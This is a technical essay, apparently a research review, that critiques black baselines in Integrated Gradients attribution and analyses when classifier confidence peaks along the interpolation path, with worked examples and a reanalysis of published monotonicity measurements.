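Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe the same problem in recordings of pressure in the oesophagus. Low values there can mean that the muscle contractions that move food towards the stomach are absent, a sign of disease. A baseline of low values then matches the diseased regions, so the factor vanishes where it should be largest. In one recording they show, a baseline of zeros produces attributions outside the region of interest.

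Choi and colleagues looked for the effect in ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions. When the brightness or saturation of a photograph was altered, IG from black failed to pick out dark features such as the hull of a boat and the top of a boot. They present these results as pictures without scores, so it is hard to tell how common or large the effect is. The pictures also don't separate the effect of the factor from that of the gradients. Brightening a pixel from 0.05 to 0.15 triples its factor, which on its own should make the pixel easier to see in the heatmap. If it remains faint, its gradients may be small as well. A more direct test would darken one object in steps, confirm at each step that the network still depends on it, and record how its share of the credit changes.

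### Is zero credit a mistake?

Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution relative to a baseline, so a black pixel should receive no attribution when the baseline is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* criticizes the results but agrees that, if the baseline represents what is missing, IG should not highlight missing features as important. Applied work still relies on this reading. For example, *MvBody* (2025), which predicts caesarean sections from body scans, uses black images as baselines on the ground that they represent an absence of signal.

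Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, offer a fuller defence of black. They compare a baseline to the stationary road against which we measure a car's speed. They argue that people implicitly compare a picture with a completely black one when they describe what is in it, and that both humans and models base their understanding on pixel values, for which the implicit baseline is 0. A model can still produce output for a black image, as the object detector DETR does when it returns boxes and class scores for one, so they treat whatever the model returns for black as the zero point of the explanation.

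This is consistent with completeness, but it gives no strong reason to choose black. Zero is the start of the scale for storing light intensity, but it need not be special to the network, which doesn't even receive black as zero after normalisation. Treating the output for black as the zero point also hides whatever the model infers from blackness. For the darkness detector, it leaves 0 to explain out of a score of 5. The comparison with speed has the same limit. A passenger seated on a moving train has a speed of 0 relative to the train, which is correct but doesn't show how fast the passenger is moving relative to the ground.

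Choi and colleagues call the result a colour bias. They argue that it comes from the choice of a black baseline, which introduces an assumption not present in the trained model, namely that near-black features are unimportant.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish between the departures from black that raised the score and the pixels the model used. IG from a black baseline identifies the departures. A black pixel hasn't departed from black, so its attribution of 0 is correct. To find out whether the model used a pixel, we have to change it and see whether the output changes. In the two-pixel example, turning the dark pixel white lowers the score from 1 to 0, and so does turning the bright pixel black. The model therefore uses both pixels, but IG from black credits only the bright one.

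The defenders are therefore right about what the score means, but it can still mislead people about what the model used, as the critics say. This matters to the extent that people read heatmaps as showing what the model used, and they commonly do. Even *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* introduces attribution by saying that a score close to zero indicates that the feature "did not influence the network output", which is not a safe conclusion for a black pixel when the baseline is also black.

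The critics' examples don't prove that the networks used the dark regions, either. The killer whale's black skin may have been important to Inception V4, but the network could also have relied on the white patches or the water. Someone would have to alter the black skin and measure the output to find out. Sundararajan and colleagues require that a feature get zero attribution if the output doesn't depend on it, and IG meets this requirement. But IG also gives zero to black pixels that the network does use, so the heatmap can't show whether the skin mattered.

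We know more about what the network used in an artificial dataset. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a version of MNIST in which a patch in the top left corner of each image encodes the digit y with an intensity of 255 × y/9, on a scale from 0 to 255. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. The article explained this network with a different method, but we can work out the effect of a black baseline from the IG formula. The factor is 1 for a 9, whose patch is white, but only 0.11 for a 1. For a 0, the patch is black, so IG gives it an attribution of exactly 0 whether the network recognises zeros by their black corner or ignores the corner.

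## How confidence can peak between the black image and the input

Every point αx on the path from black is the entire photograph, only dimmer. The curve therefore shows how the network responds as the photograph gets brighter, and confidence doesn't have to be highest at full brightness. A peak partway along the path is puzzling if we instead picture the path as adding features one after another until the image is complete.

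### The path dims the whole photograph

The photograph's edges and shapes are all in the input from the first step away from black. For example, an edge between pixels of intensity 0.80 and 0.20 becomes an edge between 0.08 and 0.02 at α = 0.1. The difference shrinks from 0.60 to 0.06, but the edge is in the same place and its bright side is still four times as bright as its dark side. A person would see an almost black rectangle, but the network computes with the exact values, so a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour still gives a tenth of its full response. Moving along the path increases only the photograph's average brightness and contrast. If the original intensities have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, they have a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.05 at α = 0.2.

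*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns. These are ordered from the strongest, which usually carry the large shapes, to the weakest, which carry fine texture and noise. On the straight path, all the patterns grow at the same rate. Kim and colleagues object that noise therefore enters early and can trigger erratic gradients. This doesn't follow from the equal growth alone, because a dimmed photograph contains detail and structure in the same proportion as the original. The network would also have to be more sensitive to faint detail in the dimmed photograph than to full-strength detail in the original.

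The network may still respond to different features at different points on the path. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues looked at which pixels had large gradients at each brightness of their "reflex camera" photograph. At low α the most important pixels were on the camera, and as α grew, the region above it gained importance. They speculated that the network first recognises strong, distinctive patterns and then adjusts its prediction using weaker ones.

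If that is right, the weaker patterns need not support the same class. In this photograph they may have lowered its score slightly, since blacking out the regions above and to the left of the camera raised the score by 0.003. This is weak evidence, because the change is tiny and the importance scores ignore the sign of the gradient.

### The slope of the curve

The slope of the output g(α), which gave us completeness, also tells us when the curve rises:

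g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ∂F/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at x' + α(x − x')

The output never falls along the path if and only if this sum is at least zero at every α (leaving aside isolated points where the derivative doesn't exist). For a black baseline, the sum is Σ_i x_i × ∂F/∂x_i. No intensity x_i is negative, so the output falls wherever the negative gradients outweigh the positive ones after each is weighted by its pixel's brightness. At such a point, dimming the image slightly would increase the network's confidence.

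The sum can be small even when the individual gradients are large. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al.) plots the slope and the magnitude of the gradients for a photograph on the path from black. From about α = 0.3 onwards, the slope is close to zero while the magnitude stays high. The paper reports gradients roughly ten times as large as their component along the path. In the flat part of the curve, then, large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving a small slope. A slight shift in their balance could probably change the slope's sign, which would produce many tiny extrema there.

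A rising curve also says little about individual pixels. Choi and colleagues claim that steadily increasing confidence is enough to satisfy a weak version of Akhtar and Jalwana's criterion for valid path features, in which the gradient has the same sign at the baseline and at the image. But the slope condition constrains only the sum. Take the score

F = 3x₁ − 2x₁² − x₂ + 2x₂²

for the image (1, 1) and a black baseline. On the path, where both pixels equal α, the score is 2α, so it rises at a constant rate. The gradients are (3, −1) at black and (−1, 3) at the image. Both pixels' gradients change sign although the curve never falls. Passing F through a sigmoid to turn it into a confidence would change neither the signs nor the direction of the curve.

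For softmax confidence, we can write the slope in terms of the logits. If z_k'(α) is the slope of class k's logit along the path, then

C'(α) = C(α) × [z_c'(α) − Σ_k p_k z_k'(α)]

The sum in the brackets is the average slope of all the logits, weighted by the current confidences. Confidence in class c rises only while the slope of its logit is greater than this average.

### A network whose predicted class cannot lose confidence

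In some networks, the predicted class is guaranteed never to lose confidence along one particular path. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, study nonnegatively homogeneous networks, whose logits scale with the input:

z_k(αx) = α z_k(x)

A network has the property if every layer has it. A convolution without a constant term has it, since doubling all the inputs doubles every weighted sum. ReLU has it too, because doubling a positive input doubles the output, and doubling a negative input leaves the output at zero. Average pooling and max pooling also have it. A bias, the constant that a layer normally adds to its weighted sums, breaks the property. If z = ax + b, an input of zero gives b, but the property requires zero.

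Here x stands for the values the network actually receives, so the path αx starts at the zero tensor. At α = 0 all the logits are zero, and each of K classes has a confidence of 1/K. For class c, we can divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(αz_c), which gives

p_c(α) = 1 / Σ_k exp(−α(z_c − z_k))

where z_c and z_k are the logits at the image. If c is the predicted class, z_c − z_k is never negative. Every term in the denominator then stays the same or shrinks as α grows, and the confidence can't fall. This is the steady rise that Choi and colleagues expect, but it depends on two conditions, a network without biases and a path from the zero tensor.

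An experiment by Hesse and colleagues shows the effect of the first condition. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with and without biases, and multiplied the ImageNet validation images by smaller and smaller factors. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while the version without biases kept the same accuracy. Scaling all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order, so the predicted class stays the same, but its probability falls towards 1/K as α approaches zero. Hesse and colleagues write that the classifier's output doesn't depend on contrast, which is true of the predicted class but not of its confidence.

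They also measured how much IG from a zero baseline differs from gradient × input. In ordinary networks, the mean relative difference was 79% for AlexNet, 98% for VGG16 and 94% for a ResNet-50. Without biases, it was at most 1.2%, which they attribute to the numerical approximation of the integral. The large differences mean that the gradient changes considerably along the path. It must change for confidence to peak, but it also changes when confidence rises and flattens, so we can't tell from these figures how often confidence peaks.

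Removing the biases lowers accuracy only slightly. The share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for the ResNet-50. Someone who wants a rising curve for the predicted class could therefore train a network without biases, but that wouldn't help explain an existing network that has them.

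### A runner-up that peaks

The guarantee covers only the predicted class. Suppose a bias-free network gives three classes logits of 3, 2 and 0 at the image. On the path from the zero tensor, the logits are 3α, 2α and 0, and the confidences are:

| α | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.23 | 0.436 | 0.346 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
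| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |

Confidence in the second class rises from 0.333 to a peak of 0.346 and then falls to 0.260, even though its logit rises at a constant rate from 0 to 2. At first, the second class gains more confidence from the third class than it loses to the first. Later, the third class has little confidence left to lose, and the first class's further gains reduce confidence in the second.

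We can find the peak exactly from the slope formula. The second logit has a slope of 2, so its confidence stops rising when the weighted average slope reaches 2:

(3e^{3α} + 2e^{2α}) / (e^{3α} + e^{2α} + 1) = 2

This simplifies to e^{3α} = 2, so α = (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.231.

In a bias-free network, no class can have more than one such peak on this path. The average slope starts as the plain mean of the image's logits, here 1.67, and never decreases as α grows, because confidence shifts towards the classes with higher logits. The average slope's rate of change is the variance of the logits under the current confidences, which can't be negative. Once the average exceeds a class's own slope, it stays above it, so that class's confidence can't rise again. A class with a logit below the plain mean loses confidence from the start, and a class with a logit somewhat above it may gain confidence and then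 lose it.

The peak can be larger when there are more classes. With 1,000 classes and logits of 12 for the top class, 10 for the second and zero for the rest, confidence in the second class starts at 0.001, peaks at 0.168 near α = 0.71 and ends at 0.119. This matters when someone uses IG to explain a network's confidence in a class it didn't choose, for instance to understand a near miss. Confidence can rise above its final value in this way even if the network has no biases and gives every class equal confidence at the baseline.

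IG computed on the logit wouldn't show this peak. Every logit in this network changes at a constant rate along the path, and confidence rises and falls only because the softmax compares the logits of different classes.

### Why the guarantee does not cover black

Normalisation breaks the guarantee for a black baseline even if the network has no biases. With a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the network receives

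(αx − μ)/σ = α(x/σ) − μ/σ

The first term scales with α but the second doesn't. When the first layer applies its weights, the second term adds a constant to each weighted sum, as a bias would. The second term cancels out in a filter that only compares neighbouring pixels within one colour channel, except perhaps at the border of the image, but it has its full effect on a filter that responds to overall brightness.

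A bias-free network with a single pixel shows what can go wrong. Let the software subtract 0.5 from the intensity, so that the network receives n = x − 0.5, and let the logit of one of two classes be

z = 4 max(0, −n) + 2 max(0, n)

with the other class fixed at zero. The network responds to any departure from mid-grey. At black the logit is 2, at mid-grey 0 and at white 1, so on the path from black to white the confidence goes from 0.88 down to 0.50 and back up to 0.73. On the path from mid-grey to white, which starts at the zero tensor, it rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.73. The network and the image are the same in both cases, but only the second path has the guarantee. Black also scores higher here than the image being explained, so it is a poor baseline for this class in any case.

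In ordinary networks, biases have a similar effect in every layer. They make the set of active units depend on how bright the photograph is. Consider a ReLU unit in the first layer with a weighted input of 1 at full brightness and a bias of −0.3. On the path from black (ignoring normalisation), its output is max(0, α − 0.3), which is zero until α = 0.3 and then grows. A unit with a weighted input of −1 and a bias of 0.3 starts out active, and its output falls to zero at α = 0.3. In a bias-free network on the path from the zero tensor, no unit switches on or off, because multiplying its weighted input by a positive α can't change the sign.

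In a ReLU network with only linear layers and max or average pooling, the logits follow straight lines between these switches, and each switch can bend them upwards or downwards. A network with many thousands of units has many possible bends, and its structure doesn't make them all favour the predicted class. The guarantee doesn't cover vision transformers either, since they add position information to each patch and use operations that don't scale with their input, such as the softmax in their attention layers.

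Even without the guarantee, the confidence of a network with biases may rise all the way from the black image to a given photograph. How often this happens has to be measured.

### A predicted class that peaks

A single hidden unit is enough to make the predicted class overshoot. Let the image have two pixels and let the logit of one of two classes be

z = 8x₁ − 7.5 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.2)

The other class has a logit of zero, so confidence in the first class is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^{−z}). The first pixel is evidence for the first class. The hidden unit sums both pixels and provides evidence against that class once the sum exceeds 1.2.

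For the image (1, 1) and a black baseline, both pixels equal α along the path. Up to α = 0.6 their total is at most 1.2, the hidden unit is silent and the logit is 8α. After that the unit is active and the logit is

8α − 7.5(2α − 1.2) = 9 − 7α

| α | Logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The network predicts this class with a confidence of 0.88 for the image at full brightness. Its confidence is higher at 60% brightness and is again 0.88 at 25%. This follows from the slope condition, because the logit's gradients for the two pixels add up to 8 before α = 0.6 (8 and 0) and to −7 afterwards (0.5 and −7.5). This change in the gradients also affects how IG divides the credit between the pixels.

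The model's confidence on the black image is 0.50 for each class, which is as neutral as a two-class output can be, so the peak doesn't come from features in that image. It comes from a unit that starts to respond partway along the path. The peak would appear in the same place in a plot of the logit, unlike the runner-up's peak, which appears only in the confidence.

The peak requires the threshold of 1.2. Without it, the logit along the path would be 8α − 15α = −7α. The network would then predict the other class, and its confidence in that class would rise steadily from 0.50 to 0.999, as guaranteed for bias-free networks. In a real network, the threshold could come from preprocessing instead of a bias in the hidden unit. If the software subtracted 0.6 from each pixel before passing it to the network, a unit that added the two values would become active at the same point.

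The confidence curve can also make such a turn look smaller than it is. In this example the logit loses more than half of its peak value, but the confidence drops only from 0.992 to 0.88. If the logit fell from 9.2 to 6.9, the confidence would drop from 0.9999 to 0.999, a change too small to see on a plot. The confidence curve may therefore look flat even when the logit has a clear peak.

This example shows that a peak is possible, but not that real classifiers contain such units. A plausible counterpart would be a background texture detector that does not respond to faint texture but raises the score of a different class once the texture is strong enough. Testing this would require finding a peak in a real network, identifying the units that switch on near it, and checking whether the peak disappears when those units are held at zero.

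### Dimmed photographs and the training data

Biases and normalisation allow the confidence curve to change direction along the path, but whether it does depends on training. The usual training loss for a photograph is −log p_c, where c is the correct class, and it includes no term for the same photograph at a tenth of its brightness. Sarpong and Commey argue that the early part of the path from a zero baseline lies outside the range of the training data, so the model has to extrapolate there and the data don't constrain its gradients. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) warns that a black baseline far from the training data can create artefacts or miss relevant features.

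In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues raised a related worry about a rival method, which visits images in which some pixels have their baseline values and others their original ones. They speculated that such mixtures could differ enough from the training data to distort the attributions. The straight path avoids these mixtures, but it doesn't avoid all unfamiliar inputs. A photograph at 2% of its brightness has a natural layout, but few training photographs are likely to be that dark.

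*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reports a result that hints that confidence is more likely to fall along the path when the baseline is unfamiliar to the model. On an artificial dataset with two features, IG gave only positive attributions when the baseline lay inside the data distribution, and a mixture of positive and negative ones when it lay outside. Confidence can fall only where some feature contributes negatively to the slope, so the negative attributions are consistent with a fall. They are weak evidence of one, because confidence can rise steadily while one feature has a negative attribution, and it can dip briefly while every attribution is positive.

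Unfamiliarity explains why confidence can rise or fall early on the path, but not why it should be higher in the middle than at the end. If unfamiliar images made the network less confident, confidence would be low near black and rise as the photograph approached its normal brightness, as the usual reading of IG assumes. The experiment with the ordinary AlexNet is some evidence for this, since its accuracy dropped as the images got fainter. However, the faded photographs that Hesse and colleagues show approach the grey of the zero tensor instead of black, and confidence could still peak above its final value on many individual images even when average accuracy drops.

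An overshoot at α = 0.6 is harder to attribute to unfamiliar inputs than one at α = 0.05, because a photograph with an average intensity of 0.45 still averages 0.27 at α = 0.6, which is dim but not unusual. For some photographs, the full-brightness version may be the less typical one. If an overexposed picture has an average intensity of 0.80, dimming it to α = 0.56 lowers the average to 0.45. A network could be more confident about the dimmed copy, although dimming would not restore clipped highlights. One could test this conjecture by checking whether overshoots are more common among the brightest photographs.

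Brightness augmentation, a common training technique, multiplies a photograph's intensities by a random factor, say between 0.6 and 1.4, and keeps the label. Software normally does this before normalisation, so factors below 1 produce images that lie exactly on the path from black. Training then rewards high confidence at every α from 0.6 to 1, which should make large falls within that range rarer. The augmented images don't directly constrain confidence below 0.6, where the curve could still take almost any shape.

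The augmentation would flatten the confidence curve rather than make it rise steadily. Training uses the same label at 60% brightness as at full brightness, so the loss is lowest when confidence is 1 at both. A network that learned this perfectly would have a flat curve over the whole range. In practice the curve would be nearly flat, and its highest point could lie anywhere in the range. The number of interior extrema might then increase even as their size decreased. Choi and colleagues note a similar effect for other baselines, where models trained with augmentations such as colour changes and blurring can be at least as confident about blurred or lightly noised images as about the originals. Extending this to dimmed images is an inference, but the mechanism is the same.

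If the random factor could reach zero, the network would see black images with every label in the dataset. It couldn't tell them apart, so its loss on them would be lowest if it gave each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If the classes were equally common, the output for black would then be almost perfectly even. Augmentation could thus make black more neutral and also make confidence change less as the path nears the photograph.

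A controlled test would be to train the same network several times with different ranges of brightness and compare the confidence curves for the same photographs. If unfamiliar brightness causes the large overshoots, they should shrink within the training range and persist below it. If they also persist within the range, the cause is more likely either competition between classes or units that respond only above a certain brightness.

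## What has been measured along the path

Choi and colleagues claim that confidence peaks between black and the photograph. They support this with a proof they credit to Akhtar and Jalwana and with their own measurements on six networks. The measurements are stronger evidence than the citation, but they show less about peaks than one might expect.

### Where the claim about extrema comes from

Choi and colleagues use the word "prove" and cite *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023). In its abstract, Akhtar and Jalwana describe conditions under which path methods avoid counter-intuitive attributions, and a way of integrating over paths that conforms better to game theory, but they don't mention confidence, extrema or black images. The main text of a preprint version, which they revised for computer-vision readers, contains no theorem about confidence extrema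 and no confidence curve. The conference version differs from the preprint and has an appendix, so readers would need to find the theorem there before relying on the word "prove".

Confidence does not always peak partway along the path from black to the image. For example, if a model takes a single pixel with value x and its confidence is 1/(1 + e^{−x}), it becomes steadily more confident from black to any brighter value. A proof could show that peaks are possible, or that they occur under some stated condition, but we have to measure how often they occur for trained classifiers on real photographs.

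Elsewhere in the paper, Choi and colleagues cite Akhtar and Jalwana for a different condition, that confidence must increase "without intermediate inflection points". At an inflection point, a curve changes the direction in which it bends, but it doesn't necessarily turn downwards. For example, the curve 1/(1 + e^{−10(α − 0.5)}) has an inflection point at α = 0.5 and never falls. Choi and colleagues probably mean turning points, since ruling out inflection points would exclude many ordinary curves that start flat, climb and level off.

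They also attribute the extrema to "ambiguous path features", but Akhtar and Jalwana's test for valid path features concerns the gradients of individual pixels. In the earlier two-pixel example, both gradients changed sign while the score rose at a constant rate, so a theorem about the signs of gradients would not by itself show anything about peaks in confidence.

### The correlations of Choi and colleagues

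To measure how steadily confidence rises, Choi and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between the position on the path and the model's confidence. A score of 1 means that confidence increased at every step they sampled. They compared IG with their own method, UNI, whose baseline is a slightly altered copy of the photograph, optimised to lower the model's confidence. These are the means, with the spread they report:

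| Network | IG | UNI |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 ± 0.460 | 0.97 ± 0.222 |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 0.28 ± 0.615 | 0.95 ± 0.258 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.76 ± 0.379 | 0.99 ± 0.121 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 ± 0.474 | 0.94 ± 0.286 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.71 ± 0.399 | 0.89 ± 0.396 |
| Swin-T | 0.88 ± 0.326 | 0.97 ± 0.189 |

IG scores lower than UNI on every network, and EfficientNet stands out. However, UNI has two advantages in this comparison. Its algorithm searches for a baseline with lower confidence than the photograph, and it keeps that baseline very close to the photograph, so confidence has little distance over which to reverse direction.

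The same table has results for two other methods. Blur IG, which starts from a blurred copy of the photograph, has means between 0.27 and 0.88. It does better than IG on two networks, worse on three and equally well on Swin-T. Guided IG, which replaces the straight line with an adaptive path, has means between 0.38 and 0.46 and does better than IG only on EfficientNet. Confidence can therefore fall even when the baseline isn't black or the path isn't straight.

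Choi and colleagues leave out details needed to interpret these figures. They don't state how many photographs they averaged over; the 10,000 random images they mention were for a different test, which deletes and inserts pixels. They also don't state which baseline IG used in this comparison. It was probably black, because they describe IG as using a black reference image, but "black" could mean a tensor of zeros after normalisation, which is grey. They use 15 steps along the path by default and don't report a different number for the correlations.

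It is also unclear whether "prediction confidence" refers to the class the network predicted or to the correct label. If it refers to the correct label, misclassified photographs would contribute curves for a class the network did not predict, and those curves can peak even in a network where the curves for the predicted class never do.

### What a rank correlation can show

Spearman's correlation replaces each confidence by its rank and compares the ranks with the order of the positions. For n positions without ties, it is

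ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a point's rank by position and its rank by confidence. Suppose the confidences at five equally spaced positions are 0.01, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Their ranks are 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the differences are 0, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The squares add up to 20, and the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. A correlation of 0 suggests that confidence has no tendency to rise along the path, but in this case it jumped from 0.01 to 0.99 and then lost only 0.03.

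A much larger fall can have a much better score:

| Confidence at five positions | Correlation | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.01, 0.20, 0.60, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.89 | 0 |

The third curve never falls. It scores below 1 because three of its values tie, even though Choi and colleagues' condition allows ties. A score below 1 therefore means that the curve fell or tied somewhere, but doesn't show where it fell or by how much.

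The score also depends on the number of sampled points. Sampling the first curve's shape, one low value followed by a slow decline, at 15 points lowers the correlation from 0 to −0.63, and sampling it at 50 points lowers it to −0.88. The correlation falls because a larger share of the points lies on the decline, even though the network and the photograph are unchanged.

This matters because confidence curves tend to have a short rise and a long plateau. On most of the photographs that Sundararajan and colleagues plotted in 2016, the curve had flattened by α = 0.2. If we sample such a curve at α = 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 1, twelve of the fifteen points lie on the plateau, where a drift in the fourth decimal place in confidence affects the ranks as much as a collapse would.

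We can reproduce the table's ResNet-18 row almost exactly with an arbitrarily small drift in confidence. Suppose confidence rises over the first three points of every path, then drifts steadily upwards in 70% of the photographs and steadily downwards in the other 30%. The correlation is 1 for the first group and −0.02 for the second, which gives a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.47. These values are the same whether the downward drift runs from 0.990 to 0.989 or from 0.99 to 0.60, provided it stays above the first three values. Other mixtures would also fit the row, and nothing shows that this one is correct. But we can't tell from the published figures whether a drift is harmless or a serious loss of confidence.

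### A minimum share of photographs

The spread does allow a conclusion that the means alone don't. It gives a minimum for the share of photographs whose correlation is below 1. Let s = 1 − ρ be a photograph's shortfall from a perfect score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

share with s > 0 ≥ (mean of s)² / (mean of s²)

and the mean of s² equals the variance plus the squared mean of s. For IG on ResNet-18, the mean shortfall is 0.31 and the mean square is 0.460² + 0.31² = 0.308. The minimum share is 0.096/0.308, or 31%. The other rows work the same way:

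| Network | IG, at least | UNI, at least |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31% | 2% |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 58% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29% | 1% |
| VGG-16 | 30% | 4% |
| ViT-B-16 | 35% | 7% |
| Swin-T | 12% | 2% |

This assumes that the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across photographs. They are too large to be standard errors unless the sample was tiny. The standard deviation of a correlation can't exceed 1, so the standard error over 10,000 photographs would be at most 0.01.

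These are minimums, and the actual shares could be far higher. They are good evidence that, on the path Choi and colleagues used for IG, confidence often fails to rise at every step. The strict version of the second claim, that C(α) never falls, is very unlikely to hold for trained ImageNet classifiers in general. (Exact ties could account for part of the shortfall, but it would be surprising if they accounted for most of it.)

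For EfficientNet, at least about 9% of the photographs must have a negative correlation, meaning that higher confidences tend to come earlier on the path. If no correlation were negative, no shortfall s would exceed 1, so the mean of s² could not exceed the mean of s. But the mean of s² is 0.897 and the mean of s is 0.72. Since s² − s is at most 2, the share of photographs with a negative correlation is at least (0.897 − 0.72)/2. On these photographs, confidence could still rise steeply at the start and then decline slightly, as in the 15-point example.

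Choi and colleagues describe the paths of their own method, UNI, as "monotonic", but the same reasoning counts against this, because UNI's mean correlations are all below 1. UNI's baselines make a steady rise much more common, but on ViT-B-16 at least 3% of the photographs must still have a negative correlation.

Choi and colleagues also plot the paths of individual photographs for each of the six networks. They write that other methods "might encounter extrema and turning points" along these paths. Such plots can show that peaks occur, but measuring how common they are would require selecting photographs at random and counting how many have peaks.

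### The published curves

Researchers who study saturation have published confidence curves since 2016, but to find where the curve flattens, not to look for peaks. The closest thing to a fair sample among these curves is the set Sundararajan and colleagues plotted for thirty random photographs. They note that the curves flattened even for photographs whose final score was well below 1.0. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a curve can overshoot its final score, C(1), by at most 1 − C(1). Their reflex camera, with a final score of 0.9938, could overshoot by at most 0.0062, while a photograph with a final score of 0.40 could overshoot by up to 0.60. The curves for the less confident photographs could therefore have had large peaks, but Sundararajan and colleagues describe only flattening.

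Thirty photographs are too few to rule out much, however. If confidence overshot noticeably on 10% of all photographs, a random sample of thirty would include none of those about 4% of the time. A fall from 0.60 to 0.57 would also be hard to spot among thirty curves on one plot.

For the reflex camera, Sundararajan and colleagues attribute "tiny increases in the scores" to the later part of the path. The chart they refer to doesn't show whether the scores rose or fell there, because it plots the magnitude of the average pixel importance, which they compute from absolute gradients.

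The four example photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* are ones that Inception V4 classifies correctly with high confidence, so they are unlikely to show large overshoots in confidence. A chart in the article is more useful. One line shows the sum of all attributions accumulated up to position α, and another shows the total change in output, f(x) − f(x'). By the argument that gives completeness, the accumulated sum at α equals f at that position minus f at the baseline. The first line is therefore the output curve shifted to start at zero, and it rises above the second exactly where the output overshoots its value at the image. This holds apart from errors in approximating the integral, which 500 points should keep small. Anyone who computes IG can make this chart from the gradients they already have.

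The plot by Kapishnikov and colleagues covers a single photograph, and its nearly flat stretch doesn't settle whether confidence ever falls.

More recent work plots logits. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) propose weighting each gradient on the path by the slope of the output at that point. They want to emphasise what they call the decision region, where the logit climbs rapidly from zero to its final value. In one of their examples, with a black baseline, the logit rises from 0 to 7.2 between α = 0 and α = 0.2. The informative part can come even earlier: they consider the gradients at α = 0.02 alone an excellent explanation for another photograph, and their method gives particular weight to the gradients at α = 0.005 for a third. A path sampled at 15 equal steps has its first point after the baseline at α = 0.067, so it would miss anything that happens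 between the two.

The logit in the first example may have kept rising after α = 0.2. Walker and colleagues distribute their sampling points in proportion to the growth of the logit, and 31 of the 50 points fell before α = 0.2. If the allocation followed the rule exactly, the rise of 7.2 over that stretch was 62% of the total, and the logit ended near 11.6. More than a third of the rise would then have come after α = 0.2. This estimate is rough because the algorithm rounds, but it gives a reason not to treat everything after the steep part as saturated.

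Their sampling rule also assumes that the logit doesn't fall. In the two-pixel example from earlier, the logit rises from 0 to 4.8 at α = 0.6 and then falls to 2. With 50 points to distribute over a net increase of 2, the rule assigns 120 points to the rise and −70 to the fall. Their proof that the method shares IG's formal properties also assumes that the output never decreases.

Left-IG (Miglani and colleagues, 2020) would miss the peak in a different way. Walker and colleagues describe it as cutting off the path once the output reaches 90% of its final value. In the two-pixel example, the final logit is 2, so the cut comes when the logit reaches 1.8, at α = 0.225. The method discards the rest of the path, including the peak at α = 0.6. A study that examines only the path up to such a cut can't detect an overshoot.

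Walker and colleagues ran their method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with each of three networks (ResNet101, ResNet152 and ResNeXt), using a black baseline. The method first evaluates the logit at evenly spaced points along the path, 50 in their set-up, so they must have computed about 15,000 logit curves. They used these curves to place the sampling points and reported benchmark scores for the resulting heatmaps, but they didn't report how many of the curves fell, by how much, or where.

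### What a better measurement would report

None of these works reports how many photographs have confidence that overshoots by more than a stated amount. Counting them would take little computation, since it requires only the network's outputs, not gradients. Evaluating 1,000 photographs at 101 positions each takes about as many runs of the network as classifying the ImageNet validation set of 50,000 photographs twice.

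The first number to record for each photograph is the size of the overshoot,

O = max over 0 < α < 1 of C(α) − C(1)

or zero if this is negative, together with the α at which the maximum occurs. The position matters because unfamiliar darkness is a plausible cause only for peaks close to black. The share of photographs with O above 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 would show whether the overshoots are mostly wobbles on a plateau.

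Overshoot alone would miss some falls, such as the one in the earlier curve that dips from 0.60 to 0.50 on its way to 0.90. The largest drop between any earlier and any later position,

D = max over α < β of C(α) − C(β)

is 0.10 for this curve and would catch the dip. It also catches the case in which black itself has the highest confidence, provided that the measurement includes α = 0.

When confidence C is near 1, large changes in the log-odds, ln(C/(1 − C)), barely change it, so a study should compute the same two numbers for the log-odds as well. The log-odds rise exactly when confidence rises, so both curves peak in the same places. The study should also plot the class's raw logit separately, to show whether a fall in confidence comes from a drop in the class's own score or only from rises in other classes' scores.

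It isn't always clear which of these quantities a paper has plotted. Walker and colleagues call theirs a logit and report a value of 7.2, which can't be a probability, but their formal definition restricts the output to values between 0 and 1.

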